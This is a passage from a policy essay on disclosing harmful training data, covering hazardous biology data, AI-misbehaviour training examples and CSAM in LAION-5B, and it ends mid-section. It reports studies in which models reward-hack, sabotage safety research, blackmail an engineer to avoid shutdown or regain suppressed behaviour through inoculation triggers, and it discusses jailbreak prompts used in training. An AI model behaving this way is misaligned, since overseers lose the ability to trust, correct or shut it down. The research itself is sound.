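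*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes another method, in which the model learns to give hazardous answers after a special marker and to refuse without it. When the developer hosts the model, only its server can insert the marker. Anyone running a downloaded copy could also insert it, so the method offers little protection for open-weight models.

Anthropic offers one model at two levels of access. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes Fable as the general release, with extra safeguards against some biology and cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic said that the previous versions of the two had the same weights and that only vetted partners defending critical software could use Mythos. These partners benefit from knowledge that filtering the training data might have removed, but anyone who stole the weights would get it too.

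### What developers tell the public

OpenAI has disclosed that it filtered the pretraining data for gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model, to remove harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", using filters built for an earlier model, GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), a paper on the same model, adds that the developers roughly halved the amount of data from several biology datasets. The developer that used batch B increased its weight instead, and could report that just as briefly.

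Statements about closed models tend to be vaguer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company trained the model on diverse datasets and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which EU law requires, describes the text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". Anthropic's description of the data for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 mentions "deduplication and classification". Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists pornography, violence and child abuse material as examples of filtered content. A reader could not tell from these statements whether a developer had removed a virology collection, kept it or tripled its weight in the training data.

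O'Brien and colleagues similarly complained in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or whether it worked. Stella Biderman, a co-author, told Fortune (2025) that companies keep quiet about pretraining because of competition and worries about copyright, neither of which has to do with attackers.

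Developers of specialised models are often more open. Maiwald and colleagues note that the training data for Evo 2, a genome model, leaves out viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi), and that the training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, leaves out a large set of viral proteins. Roland and colleagues name the archives from which they took their virology and nuclear physics papers, and say they used about 40 million tokens per subject. They sampled those papers at three times the normal rate, the kind of extra weight that batch B received.

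### Would disclosure help an attacker?

The security objection to disclosing more is that attackers would learn which model to use and what to train it on. The strength of this objection depends on whether the developer discloses the category, the amount or the sources of the data.

An attacker would learn very little from a statement that a general-purpose model was trained on virology papers. Most such models are trained on scientific text, and an attacker can test a model's knowledge by asking it questions. A statement that a category is *missing* could be more useful, because the attacker would learn what to put back. Maiwald and colleagues describe how Black and colleagues did this with Evo 2, fine-tuning it on the kind of viral genomes that its developers had left out and improving some of its dual-use capabilities. Even without disclosure, though, an attacker who noticed that the model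 did poorly on those viruses would probably have guessed why.

The amount of hazardous text in a model's training data is a poor guide to what the model can do. In one of Maiwald and colleagues' mid-sized models, removing the proteins of human-infecting viruses, which made up 0.11% of the database, worsened predictions of viral sequences nearly two-thirds as much as removing 4.8% of the database. An attacker comparing two models would learn little from their token counts, but a regulator would learn more because giving hazardous text extra weight is a sign of intent.

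Published capability tests already give attackers better information than either kind of disclosure would. OpenAI reports in its system card that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports assessments of the model's capabilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A security firm found that the open model *Apertus 1.5* (2026) had limited usefulness for attacks, well below that of other common open-weight models. An attacker could use that finding to choose one of the others. OpenAI also tested a version of gpt-oss that it had fine-tuned to be dangerous, and its *gpt-oss model card* reports that this version still fell short of the company's "High" level of capability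 in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

However, two open-weight models could both fail a test of dangerous biology, one because its developer filtered the data and the other because its developer trained on everything and suppressed the knowledge afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest that the dangerous knowledge would be much easier to restore in the second model, so disclosing the data would show an attacker which model to pick. It would also give regulators and customers the fact they most need to judge how safe the model is. I expect disclosure to help customers more than attackers, because an attacker could discover the difference with a short fine-tuning run, which a customer is unlikely to try.

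The objection is strongest against naming sources, but a broad name reveals much less than a list of documents. Europe PMC, which Roland and colleagues name, is a general archive of biomedical papers, and knowing that a model was trained on it doesn't help anyone find a dangerous paper. A list of the documents that a hazard filter flagged would save an attacker the work of searching and sorting. If the computing time for an attack costs less than $100, that work may be the most expensive part. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but withheld the filtered documents as a precaution. Maiwald and colleagues published their method but withheld the data, the model weights and the fine-tuning code.

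The objection also holds for hazardous text that isn't public. Naming the owner of a small private collection could lead a thief to it, and publishing the instructions for generating synthetic hazardous text could let others generate it too. A detailed account of a specialised biology model's training data might also give an attacker information that published tests do not, because, as Maiwald and colleagues note, no benchmark yet connects a protein model's scores to the risk of real harm.

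*Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment techniques could serve censorship, warns that developers can use the methods that filter out dangerous texts to remove historical events or political viewpoints as well. If a company could cite security grounds for keeping even the broad categories it filters secret, outsiders could not tell whether it was removing weapons information or political content.

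For batch B, the developer could say publicly that it trained the model on a licensed collection of virology and toxicology papers, how large the collection was, and how many times it was repeated in training. This wouldn't help an attacker much. The titles of the individual papers are better shared only with a regulator.

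## Examples of AI misbehaviour used to train AI

Batch C of the test mixture, which consists of transcripts of an assistant lying and cheating, is the closest to normal practice. Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests by training it on examples of such requests, and often teach it to prefer honest answers by including dishonest ones for comparison.

### Refusals, rejected answers and adversarial prompts

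In the simplest case, a training example pairs a harmful request with a refusal, and the model learns to imitate the refusal. Preference training, such as DPO, pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one, and the rejected answer can be harmful. Developers also write adversarial prompts, which disguise a harmful request as, for example, fiction or an instruction from the company, and train the model to refuse them.

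Safety data makes up a noticeable share of post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* used a public mixture of 2.15 million conversations, of which 150,000 (about 7%) were safety examples, followed by 270,000 preference pairs, of which 26,000 (about 10%) concerned safety. Most of the safety data dealt with misuse by people, such as requests for toxic text, and little dealt with deception by the AI.

More convincing adversarial prompts can make better training data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trained a model on harmful requests and jailbreak attempts. Anthropic then added unused software tools and more elaborate background instructions to the same requests. Some of these instructions described a situation where helping would supposedly be acceptable. With these additions, the model improved slightly faster on tests of different misbehaviour,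 such as blackmail.

The way a developer uses an example of misbehaviour matters a great deal. In one invented record, a user asks an AI assistant how many chairs are on an office inventory. The assistant replies that it counted 40, but the log shows that it never opened the file.

| Use of the record | Likely lesson for the model |
|---|---|
| An answer to imitate | Claim to have done work that it hasn't done |
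| The worse answer in a pair, next to one that admits the file is unopened | Prefer the admission |
| An answer to imitate, after an added instruction to make up a number | Make up numbers when told to |
| A scene in a story that explains why the lie was wrong | Expect AI assistants to be honest |
| A labelled example for a separate lie detector | None, because the main model never sees it |

The sentence about the 40 chairs is the same in every row. Someone who found it in a sample of the data couldn't tell whether the developer was teaching the model to lie without seeing the surrounding text and knowing which kind of training it was used in.

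### How a narrow bad example spreads

Training a model to imitate bad answers can affect much more than the task in the examples. Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI discovered this by accident in 2025, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw. Nothing in the data identified the code as insecure.

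The model learned to write insecure code, but it also wrote that AIs should enslave humans and suggested muffins laced with antifreeze to a user who was tired of her husband. It gave clearly malicious answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Misalignment usually means that an AI acts against the goals or values its developers intended. The model refused their request for a napalm recipe, so a test that consisted only of harmful requests could have missed the problem.

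Other researchers got higher rates from models fine-tuned on bad medical or financial advice, which gave malicious answers 40% of the time, Quanta Magazine reports. The effect also varies by model. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, showed no misalignment after the insecure-code training unless asked for code.

Betley and colleagues also ran a control experiment that matters for disclosure. They kept the insecure code the same but changed the users' messages to request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. Their explanation was that an assistant that secretly adds flaws to someone's program is probably malicious, but one that gives flawed code to a teacher who asks for it need not be.

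*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that the legitimate-purpose data used as a control can also cause misalignment. GPT-4.1 trained on this data answered ordinary questions normally. But when the questions were reworded to resemble the training data, by adding that the user was preparing class materials and that the request was for legitimate purposes only, the model gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wording, so the wording alone did not cause the misalignment. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%.

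Diluting bad examples with good ones can hide the damage in a similar way. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the original, unexplained insecure code with helpful conversations. Even when the code made up 90% of the mix, GPT-4o's misalignment rate on ordinary questions stayed below 0.4%. But when they told the model to format its answer as Python code, the rate was 25%, and still 22.3% when insecure code made up a fifth of the data. The share of bad examples is therefore a poor guide to how badly the model will behave when a prompt resembles them.

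### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

If an explanation in the training data can limit the harm, developers can add one. Two papers published in October 2025 tested this idea, called inoculation prompting. The developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to each training example, then removes the instruction when the model goes into use.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) illustrate the technique with a harmless example. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered other questions in English, though still often in capitals. Their explanation is that training changes a model most when it predicts the examples poorly. The instruction already makes Spanish likely, so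 the model can predict the answers without learning to use Spanish in general.

The same method worked on insecure code. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example greatly reduced emergent misalignment, though the model still learned to write insecure code. An instruction describing the code's subtle errors also worked, but a placebo of similar length and style that mentioned writing code without mentioning the errors did not. Tan and colleagues concluded that the messages in Betley's control that gave a legitimate purpose had also worked as a kind of inoculation.

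In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested four other kinds of bad data. One was reward hacking, which means passing the check that determines a reward without doing the task. They trained a small model only on programs that passed one visible test by returning its expected answer and failed on anything else. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote more correct programs after this training than before.

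Another of their datasets, 24,000 pairs of Reddit posts and toxic replies, resembled batch A. When training prompts asked for "a very mean and disrespectful response", the model's later replies were less harassing than those of a model trained without the request and asked to be polite afterwards. Training prompts that asked for a reply that would set off a moderation system did not work. Elsewhere, an instruction to "behave" as if the user's answer was correct reduced flattery much more than the same instruction with the word "respond". According to a post by Anthropic on the same work, longer training also weakened the method in some cases.

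Inoculation can leave a trigger behind. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on personal facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, together with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without the instruction, most of these models rarely or never called themselves Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. When the researchers put the instruction back, the inoculated models did so close to 100% of the time. Some even reacted to an instruction *never* to adopt an unexpected character.

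### When the model writes its own bad examples

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training rewards the attempts that pass a check. If the check is faulty, the model can produce thousands of examples of cheating and learn from them, even though nobody put any in a dataset. A rule that required disclosure only of datasets would leave these examples out.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained models on coding tasks that could be passed by cheating. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. When models were told during training that cheating was acceptable, they still cheated but did not become misaligned more broadly.

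Jose and Stastny reproduced this result with Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They changed the tests for 103 coding problems so that a correct program would fail. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, but models told that cheating was acceptable scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. In a separate replication, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from this kind of instruction in the models they tested, so a developer can't assume it will work.

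Jose and Stastny also moved the message to an earlier stage, training the model on about 56,000 AI-written documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and repair weaknesses. The model accepted this by every measure of belief they used, even when they argued against it. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the model's existing association between cheating and bad behaviour. The result may not hold generally, since it comes from four or five runs per condition on a single model, but it shows that a reassurance that helps when given as an instruction can backfire when it is taught through training documents.

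### Stories about good and bad AIs

A model also learns what to expect of AI systems from descriptions of them, including science fiction. *Alignment Pretraining* tested models on scenarios with two possible actions, one misaligned but tempting, such as deceiving people to avoid being shut down. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding documents about badly behaved AIs raised this to 51%, removing most discussion of AI lowered it to 31%, and adding documents about well-behaved AIs lowered it to 9%.

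The researchers wrote these documents about the same scenarios as the test questions, which might explain part of the effect. They therefore also tested the models on held-out questions with no matching documents. On these, the good documents still lowered the rate from 40% to 6%, while the bad ones made no difference. However, choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world, and each model came from a single training run.

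The good documents often describe an AI that considers deceiving its developers or seizing power and then decides against it, so some would look alarming in an audit. Surprisingly, when the researchers spread the bad documents throughout pretraining, the model was less misaligned after post-training than the one trained on ordinary web text. This resembles Li and colleagues' result with 4chan posts. But when the researchers added bad documents only near the end of pretraining, the finished model could remain more misaligned.

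Kutasov and colleagues found that stories also improved the behaviour of Anthropic's Claude. In one test, the AI could blackmail an engineer who was about to shut it down. Training Claude on documents about the principles Anthropic wants it to follow, with an emphasis on stories of AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Examples of good behaviour reduced misbehaviour more when they included the assistant's ethical reasons. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant could have advanced its goals by acting unethically but declined. This lowered misbehaviour on similar tests only from 22% to 15%. When they regenerated the transcripts so that the assistant also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Both datasets contained the same kind of temptation and the same good decision, so a content label would not distinguish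 the more effective dataset from the less effective one.

Researchers disagree about how long such effects last. Kutasov and colleagues found that the effects they studied survived later reinforcement learning. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) reversed the effect with a tiny amount of later data. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about a fictional shipping charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of those decisions with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%. Both versions of the model endorsed the charter about equally when asked about it in conversation.

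The two findings are compatible because the later training in Kutasov and colleagues' study was meant to make the model less harmful, and so worked in the same direction as the stories, while the 164 decisions worked against the charter. Safety data from an early stage may therefore be reliable only if later training doesn't contradict it, and a developer's account of one stage can be misleading without the others. Baines and colleagues note that they had to rely on public descriptions of the method, which may not match what leading companies do, and call for more openness.

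### What a useful entry would state

A statement that the training data "contains harmful content" would be true whether a model was trained to imitate insecure code or to refuse to write it. A category such as "AI deception" would help a little, but it would still cover the lie about the chairs whether the model was trained to copy it or avoid it. Even the phrase "safety and adversarial data" in Anthropic's California disclosure leaves unclear how the company used the data.

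Readers can tell the safety lesson from the hazard only if an entry also includes what the developer wanted the data to do, how it labelled or framed the data for the model, and at what stage of training it used the data. For batch C, the developer could write that late in pretraining it added AI-written transcripts of an assistant lying and cheating, each after a marker meaning "bad behaviour", to help the model recognise and avoid deception. If it had instead fine-tuned the model to imitate the same transcripts without the marker, the entry would describe something close to Betley's experiment.

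The training stage also determines how much detail about quantity is useful. A threshold based on a share of all training data would never cover 164 examples, or the 6,000 that changed GPT-4o. A rule could avoid this by requiring disclosure of the purpose of each post-training dataset, however small. It would still miss data that nobody considers harmful. Tan and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with a dataset of odd but harmless tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and a model can pass on a trait through text that seems unrelated to it.

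### Anyone can write "safety"

A developer can call any dataset safety data. A company that trained on deceptive transcripts to make its sales assistant more persuasive could say they were for detecting deception, and an outsider would have no reason to doubt that description. Even a truthful statement of purpose can mislead. Jose and Stastny could truthfully have said that they wrote their documents to prevent misalignment, although training on them made it worse.

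But the other two facts are harder to fake than the purpose. A label is part of the training data, so an inspector with a sample can check whether it is there and read it. The training stage and method also leave records, which show whether a transcript was used as an answer to imitate or as the worse answer in a pair. If the sales company says its transcripts taught the model what to avoid, but its files present them as answers to copy, an inspector can see the contradiction without knowing the company's motives.

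A label may be useless, as with the placebo instruction, or only partly effective, as with the assurance of legitimate purposes that GPT-4.1 saw in training. The developer should therefore state its purpose as a testable prediction, such as "to reduce lying about completed work", rather than something as vague as "for safety". That prediction can be tested by measuring how often the model lies about completed work, ideally in comparison with a version trained without the data.

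A test for misbehaviour should include both prompts that resemble the training data and prompts that don't. Dubiński and colleagues' results show that a model can misbehave on prompts resembling its training data and behave well on all others. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to its blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell nearly to zero. But in situations far from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training. A developer that reports a good score should also disclose whether it trained the model on something close to the test.

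If a label such as an inoculation instruction can bring back the behaviour it was meant to suppress, publishing its exact wording could let anyone who can write instructions for the model trigger that behaviour. The developer could instead tell the public that it used such an instruction, and for which behaviour, and give the wording to a regulator or auditor to test on the model.

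## Child abuse images in training sets, where possession is a crime

Images of child sexual abuse are the one kind of harmful training data that many American companies must already report to an outside body. The test mixture does not include them, but the reporting system has run long enough to show how a disclosure duty can go wrong. The history of the image dataset LAION-5B also shows how developers can acquire such images unintentionally.

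### How the images got into LAION-5B

LAION, a German non-profit, built LAION-5B for training image models. It extracted image addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, along with each image's alt text, the description a page provides for people who can't see the picture. It then used software to discard pairs where the text didn't match the image. This left about 5.8 billion entries, each with an address, the alt text and some automatic scores, such as how likely the image was to be explicit. The dataset contained no images, so anyone who wanted to train on it had to download them from the original websites.

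LAION tried to filter out illegal content with keywords and an image classifier. In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online harms, said LAION could have removed every abuse image already known to child-safety organisations if it had worked with one.

### Counting images that researchers may not view

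Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, measured how much child sexual abuse material (CSAM) the dataset linked to. US law bars most institutions from viewing such images, even to confirm what they are, so he relied on hashes, which are short codes computed from a file. A cryptographic hash matches only exact copies, while a perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, also matches slightly altered ones.

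The team first sent PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service, the addresses of images that LAION had scored as most likely to be explicit. PhotoDNA fetched each image and compared it with known abuse images, so the team never downloaded or viewed any. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may lawfully view the material, then checked the matches. The team used the confirmed matches to search the dataset for similar images, and ran those through PhotoDNA too. It also used a classifier from the non-profit Thorn to look for abuse images that nobody had yet catalogued.

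According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), the study found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them. That is about one confirmed image for every 5.8 million entries. A random sample of 10,000 entries would have had less than a 1% chance of containing any of the suspected images, so the sampling that might turn up batch A's forum posts would have been useless here.

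LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, as soon as it learned of the study, and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. *Releasing Re-LAION-5B* (LAION, 2024) reports that LAION compared the dataset with about 16 million hashes from British and Canadian child-protection organisations, plus a few thousand from Thiel, and removed 2,236 matching links.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead, while the Stanford study called its own count a significant undercount. LAION's limit applies only to images that the organisations already knew about. Thiel also considered uncatalogued images and the roughly 30% of links that no longer worked when his team checked them, and he guessed that the true number was two to five times what he had found. A model trained two years earlier may have learned from an image whose link has since died, so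 Thiel's broader estimate is more relevant for judging what went into a model, although it is partly guesswork.

Publishing the cleaned dataset created a further problem, because anyone who compared it with the old one could have used the missing links as a list of abuse images. LAION also removed about 65 million entries that combined suspicious keywords with a very high score for explicit content, because the known matches had clustered at such scores. These extra removals hide the illegal links among millions of harmless ones when the two versions are compared.

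### When a developer has been told

LAION had some warning before the study. In 2021 its lead engineer, Richard Vencu, wrote in a public chat that the team had tried to eliminate such images but that "there's no guarantee all of them are out". In August 2022 someone reported an entry with a suspicious caption. A LAION engineer replied seven months later that the link was dead and that the team had removed it anyway, 404 Media reported.

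Those warnings concerned a possibility and a single entry, whereas the Stanford study gave a count that outsiders had confirmed. LAION urged everyone with a copy to delete or clean it. A developer that trained on an old copy in 2022 probably included the images without noticing, while one that trained on the same copy in 2024 after hearing about the study included them knowingly. Neither included them deliberately, because neither wanted the images for their effect on the model.

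The law is less clear about people who still have the old images. Thiel told Hendrix that nobody was sure of their legal position, because the laws usually deal with more intentional conduct than having a thousand illegal images among nearly six billion. This uncertainty gives dataset builders a reason not to look for illegal images. Bryce Westlake, a professor of justice studies, told 404 Media that they probably ignore the problem because they have no solution, and that drawing attention to it would force them to act.

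### Models already trained on the images

Deleting a dataset doesn't change the models that learned from it. Thiel wanted platforms to stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator trained on part of LAION-5B, unless their developers had added safety measures. He estimated that there were thousands of these models. LAION took its dataset down within a day, but an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion remained easily available for another eight months, until the company Runway ML removed it, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway ML couldn't remove the copies that people had already downloaded.

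It is also unclear how much the illegal images affected these models. According to the Stanford study, they probably had some influence, especially where the same victim appeared repeatedly, but a model can also produce abuse images by combining what it has learned separately about sexual activity and about children. Removing every illegal image would therefore not make a model safe if its training data still included both pornography and ordinary photographs of children. In the EU's public summary, developers are asked to describe how they removed illegal content, but a regulator would learn more about this risk from knowing whether the data included both of those lawful kinds of image.

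### Amazon's million-report year

In the United States, electronic service providers that become aware of apparent child abuse images must report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes the reports to the police. Providers don't have to search for the images or include any particular details in a report. The duty was designed for websites and online services, and 404 Media points out that a dataset is different, so a group that only assembles datasets may not have to report.

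Amazon's case shows how many reports this duty can produce when a company does search. NCMEC received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024 and 4,700 in 2023, and the "vast majority" came from Amazon. A Bloomberg investigation, published in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), found that Amazon had been scanning data it gathered for training. The company said it removed the material before training and knew of no case in which its models had generated such images.

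Investigators could do nothing with the reports because, according to Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's reporting line, they contained almost no information about where the images came from, who had shared them or whether they were still online. Amazon replied that the data came from external sources and that "because of how this data is sourced" it didn't have those details. It told Engadget that it had warned NCMEC about this in 2024 (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*). But an image taken from the web has an address, as every entry in LAION-5B did. Either Amazon had not kept the addresses or its suppliers had not passed them on, and Amazon didn't explain which.

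Many of the reports may not have concerned abuse images. Amazon said it deliberately set its matching threshold low, which produced "a high percentage of false positives". Riana Pfefferkorn, who studies how companies report child abuse material, writes in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* (2026) that NCMEC learned this only in January 2026. She adds that Amazon's reports included neither the flagged file nor its hash, so NCMEC couldn't check the matches itself.

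The reports also misled the public for half a year. NCMEC's form has a single box marked "Generative AI", which companies tick whether an AI made the image, a user asked a chatbot for one, or a scan found an old photograph in training data. In the first half of 2025 NCMEC received 485,000 reports with the box ticked. Amazon filed 380,000 of them, and none of those involved an AI-generated image. The New York Times nevertheless presented the figures as a flood of AI-generated abuse images, and a press release for a Senate bill repeated the claim. Pfefferkorn blames NCMEC for the form and Amazon for not adding the few sentences needed to explain its numbers.

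Google and OpenAI also reported suspected abuse images from their training data. McNulty said that companies other than Amazon sent very few AI-related reports, but that those reports had enough detail for the police to use. Amazon may have reported more because it scanned more data or set a lower threshold, so the difference in volume doesn't show that its data was worse. For months, though, Amazon's models appeared to be the most prone to producing abuse images, when the company was trying to keep such images out of them. Companies that fear being seen the same way may scan less.

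A US bill would encourage more scanning. US Congress' *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025) would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to develop a framework for detecting, removing and reporting child abuse images in training data. The framework would be voluntary, and developers that followed it would get some protection from civil lawsuits, according to congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025). The site records no progress since Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced the bill in July 2025. The legal protection might persuade a nervous developer to scan its data. The bill would have made less difference at Amazon, which was already detecting, removing and reporting such images, unless the framework also set out what a report must contain.

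### Testing a model without committing a crime

Scanning the training data shows what went into a model, but to find out whether the model can produce abuse images, a tester has to try to make it produce one, and succeeding may be a crime. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records a speaker in the House of Lords warning that testers could face prosecution for images they created this way. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* (2025) adds that developers therefore can't tell when their safeguards fail or whether a fix has worked.

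Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows a minister to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to a list of offences, including making and possessing indecent images of children. The regulations can set conditions and fees for authorisation, and fines for testers who break the rules. The government's first version covered only child abuse material. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, explains that ministers extended it to extreme pornography and intimate images shared without consent. The power took effect on 29 June 2026, but testers have no defence under it until Parliament approves the regulations and the minister authorises them.

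The defence covers testing technology, and it isn't obvious that this includes inspecting a training set. An authorised tester might be able to open the data to find out whether someone had built a model to produce abuse images. A routine audit of a web crawl would probably not qualify.

The same Act creates an offence of making or possessing an AI model "made or adapted" to create child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence was not yet in force when the Act became law. The UK Government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says the offence targets offenders who optimise models for this purpose, often by training them on abuse images, and will not criminalise AI developers. The offence depends on what someone made or adapted the model to do, whereas the law defines an abuse image by what it shows. A rule on deliberate inclusion would similarly depend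 on what someone intended when they included the data.

### Which parts would work for lawful data

A designated recipient would be the easiest part to copy. The developer of the test mixture could send the titles of batch B's virology papers to one body with secure storage and expert staff, without publishing them. But a form with a single box for "harmful data" would repeat the mistake of the "Generative AI" box. For batch C, the form would need separate entries for the purpose of the lying transcripts, their label and the stage of training at which they were used.

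The fixed definition is much harder to copy. British statute defines abuse images, but the Canadian analysts still couldn't classify some because the person's age was unclear. Toxicity has no comparable boundary, as Stranisci and colleagues found when their annotators wanted to keep most of what four filters had flagged. A definition based on content would fail completely for misbehaviour examples, because the same false claim about 40 chairs can teach a model to lie or to be honest. A regulator could define a narrow part of batch B, perhaps laboratory protocols for a named list of viruses.

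Hash lists would work for some of the test mixture. Batch A is a public archive, so an auditor could hash its posts and search the training data for matches, if the developer had not edited the text. A regulator could also hash a set of dangerous papers, but it would have to keep the list private. Otherwise anyone could hash every paper in a public archive and see which ones the regulator considered dangerous. No list could contain batch C, because an AI wrote the transcripts for this developer and nobody else has a copy. A match would show only that a document was in the data, not whether the developer had given it extra weight or why.

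Under the American duty to report, a company that doesn't look for abuse images may never become aware of them, and so may never have to report. This weakness would matter less under a duty to disclose harmful data that a developer deliberately included, because the developer always knows that the data is there. If the disclosure duty also covered harmful material that developers had merely noticed, they could again avoid reporting by not checking.

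The recipient would also have a harder job than NCMEC. A company that finds an abuse image has to remove it, whether or not the image improved the model. Removing the forum posts in batch A might be the wrong response, because they could have made the finished model less abusive. To judge that, the recipient would need test results for the model as well as a description of the data.

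## The European Union's public summary and confidential file

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to describe their training data in a public summary and in a fuller file that the authorities can request. General-purpose models can do a wide range of tasks, and they include the large language models discussed so far. An official might learn from the file that the developer of the test mixture had used A, B or C on purpose, but a reader of the summary would not.

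### What the public summary is for

Article 53(1)(d) of the Act requires developers to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". They must follow a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The Commission published the template in July 2025 in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*.

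According to the Act's recital 107, an introductory passage that guides interpretation, the summary should help people with legitimate interests, "including copyright holders, to exercise and enforce their rights". The Commission lists copyright first and data protection second. It then lists customers, who could check how diverse a model's data is before building on the model, and researchers, who could study "the potential risks and harms associated with the data used". The last aim it lists is fair competition, for example by showing whether one company trained its model on another's.

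Only the aim concerning researchers gives anyone a clear reason to look for batch A, B or C, and it had little influence on the template. The Commission requires specific details only where people need them to exercise a right under EU law. A novelist has rights over her novel, but nobody has a comparable right to know that a model was trained on racial abuse. The EU's fundamental right to non-discrimination does little to help with batch A, because the Commission connects it only with the diversity of the data, and the nearest field covers regional and demographic characteristics.

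The Commission also wanted to protect trade secrets, so it kept confidential "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models". That includes most of what a reader would need to tell whether a provider included harmful data deliberately.

The summary covers every stage from pretraining to post-training, and developers of open-source models have to publish one too. It is due by the time the model goes on the EU market. If later training uses data that would change the summary, the developer has to publish an update within six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

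### What the template requires

The amount of detail depends on where the data came from. "Modality" in the table means text, image, audio or video.

| Data | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Everything in one modality | A size range and a general description of the types of content |
| Public datasets | Names and links for those above 3% of the public data in that modality, and a general description of the rest |
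| Data licensed from rightsholders | Yes or no, and the modality |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Scraped websites | The crawlers and how they behaved, the dates, the kinds of content and site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| User data | Yes or no, the modality, and which products it came from |
| Synthetic data | Yes or no, the modality, and the models that generated it |
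| Other sources, such as human-written examples | A narrative description |
| Illegal content | A general description of the measures taken to avoid or remove it |

The three size ranges for text are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The middle range is so wide that a developer would tick the same box for a model trained on the whole test mixture as for one trained only on batch A. Much of the template's structure resembles proposals by the think tank Open Future, but Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes the AI Office for using broad ranges instead of precise figures for size and composition.

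Section 3.2, on illegal content, is the only field about removing harmful material. It mentions child abuse images and terrorist content in particular, along with unauthorised use of protected works. The instructions exclude "data selection practices, for example to increase the capability of the model" from the measures to be described. Deliberately including harmful data is a data selection practice, so it is excluded. A, B and C are also all lawful, so the developer would have nothing to report about them in this field.

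The same field leaves out filters for lawful abuse, which a regulator would need to know about to interpret batch A.

### The test mixture in the template

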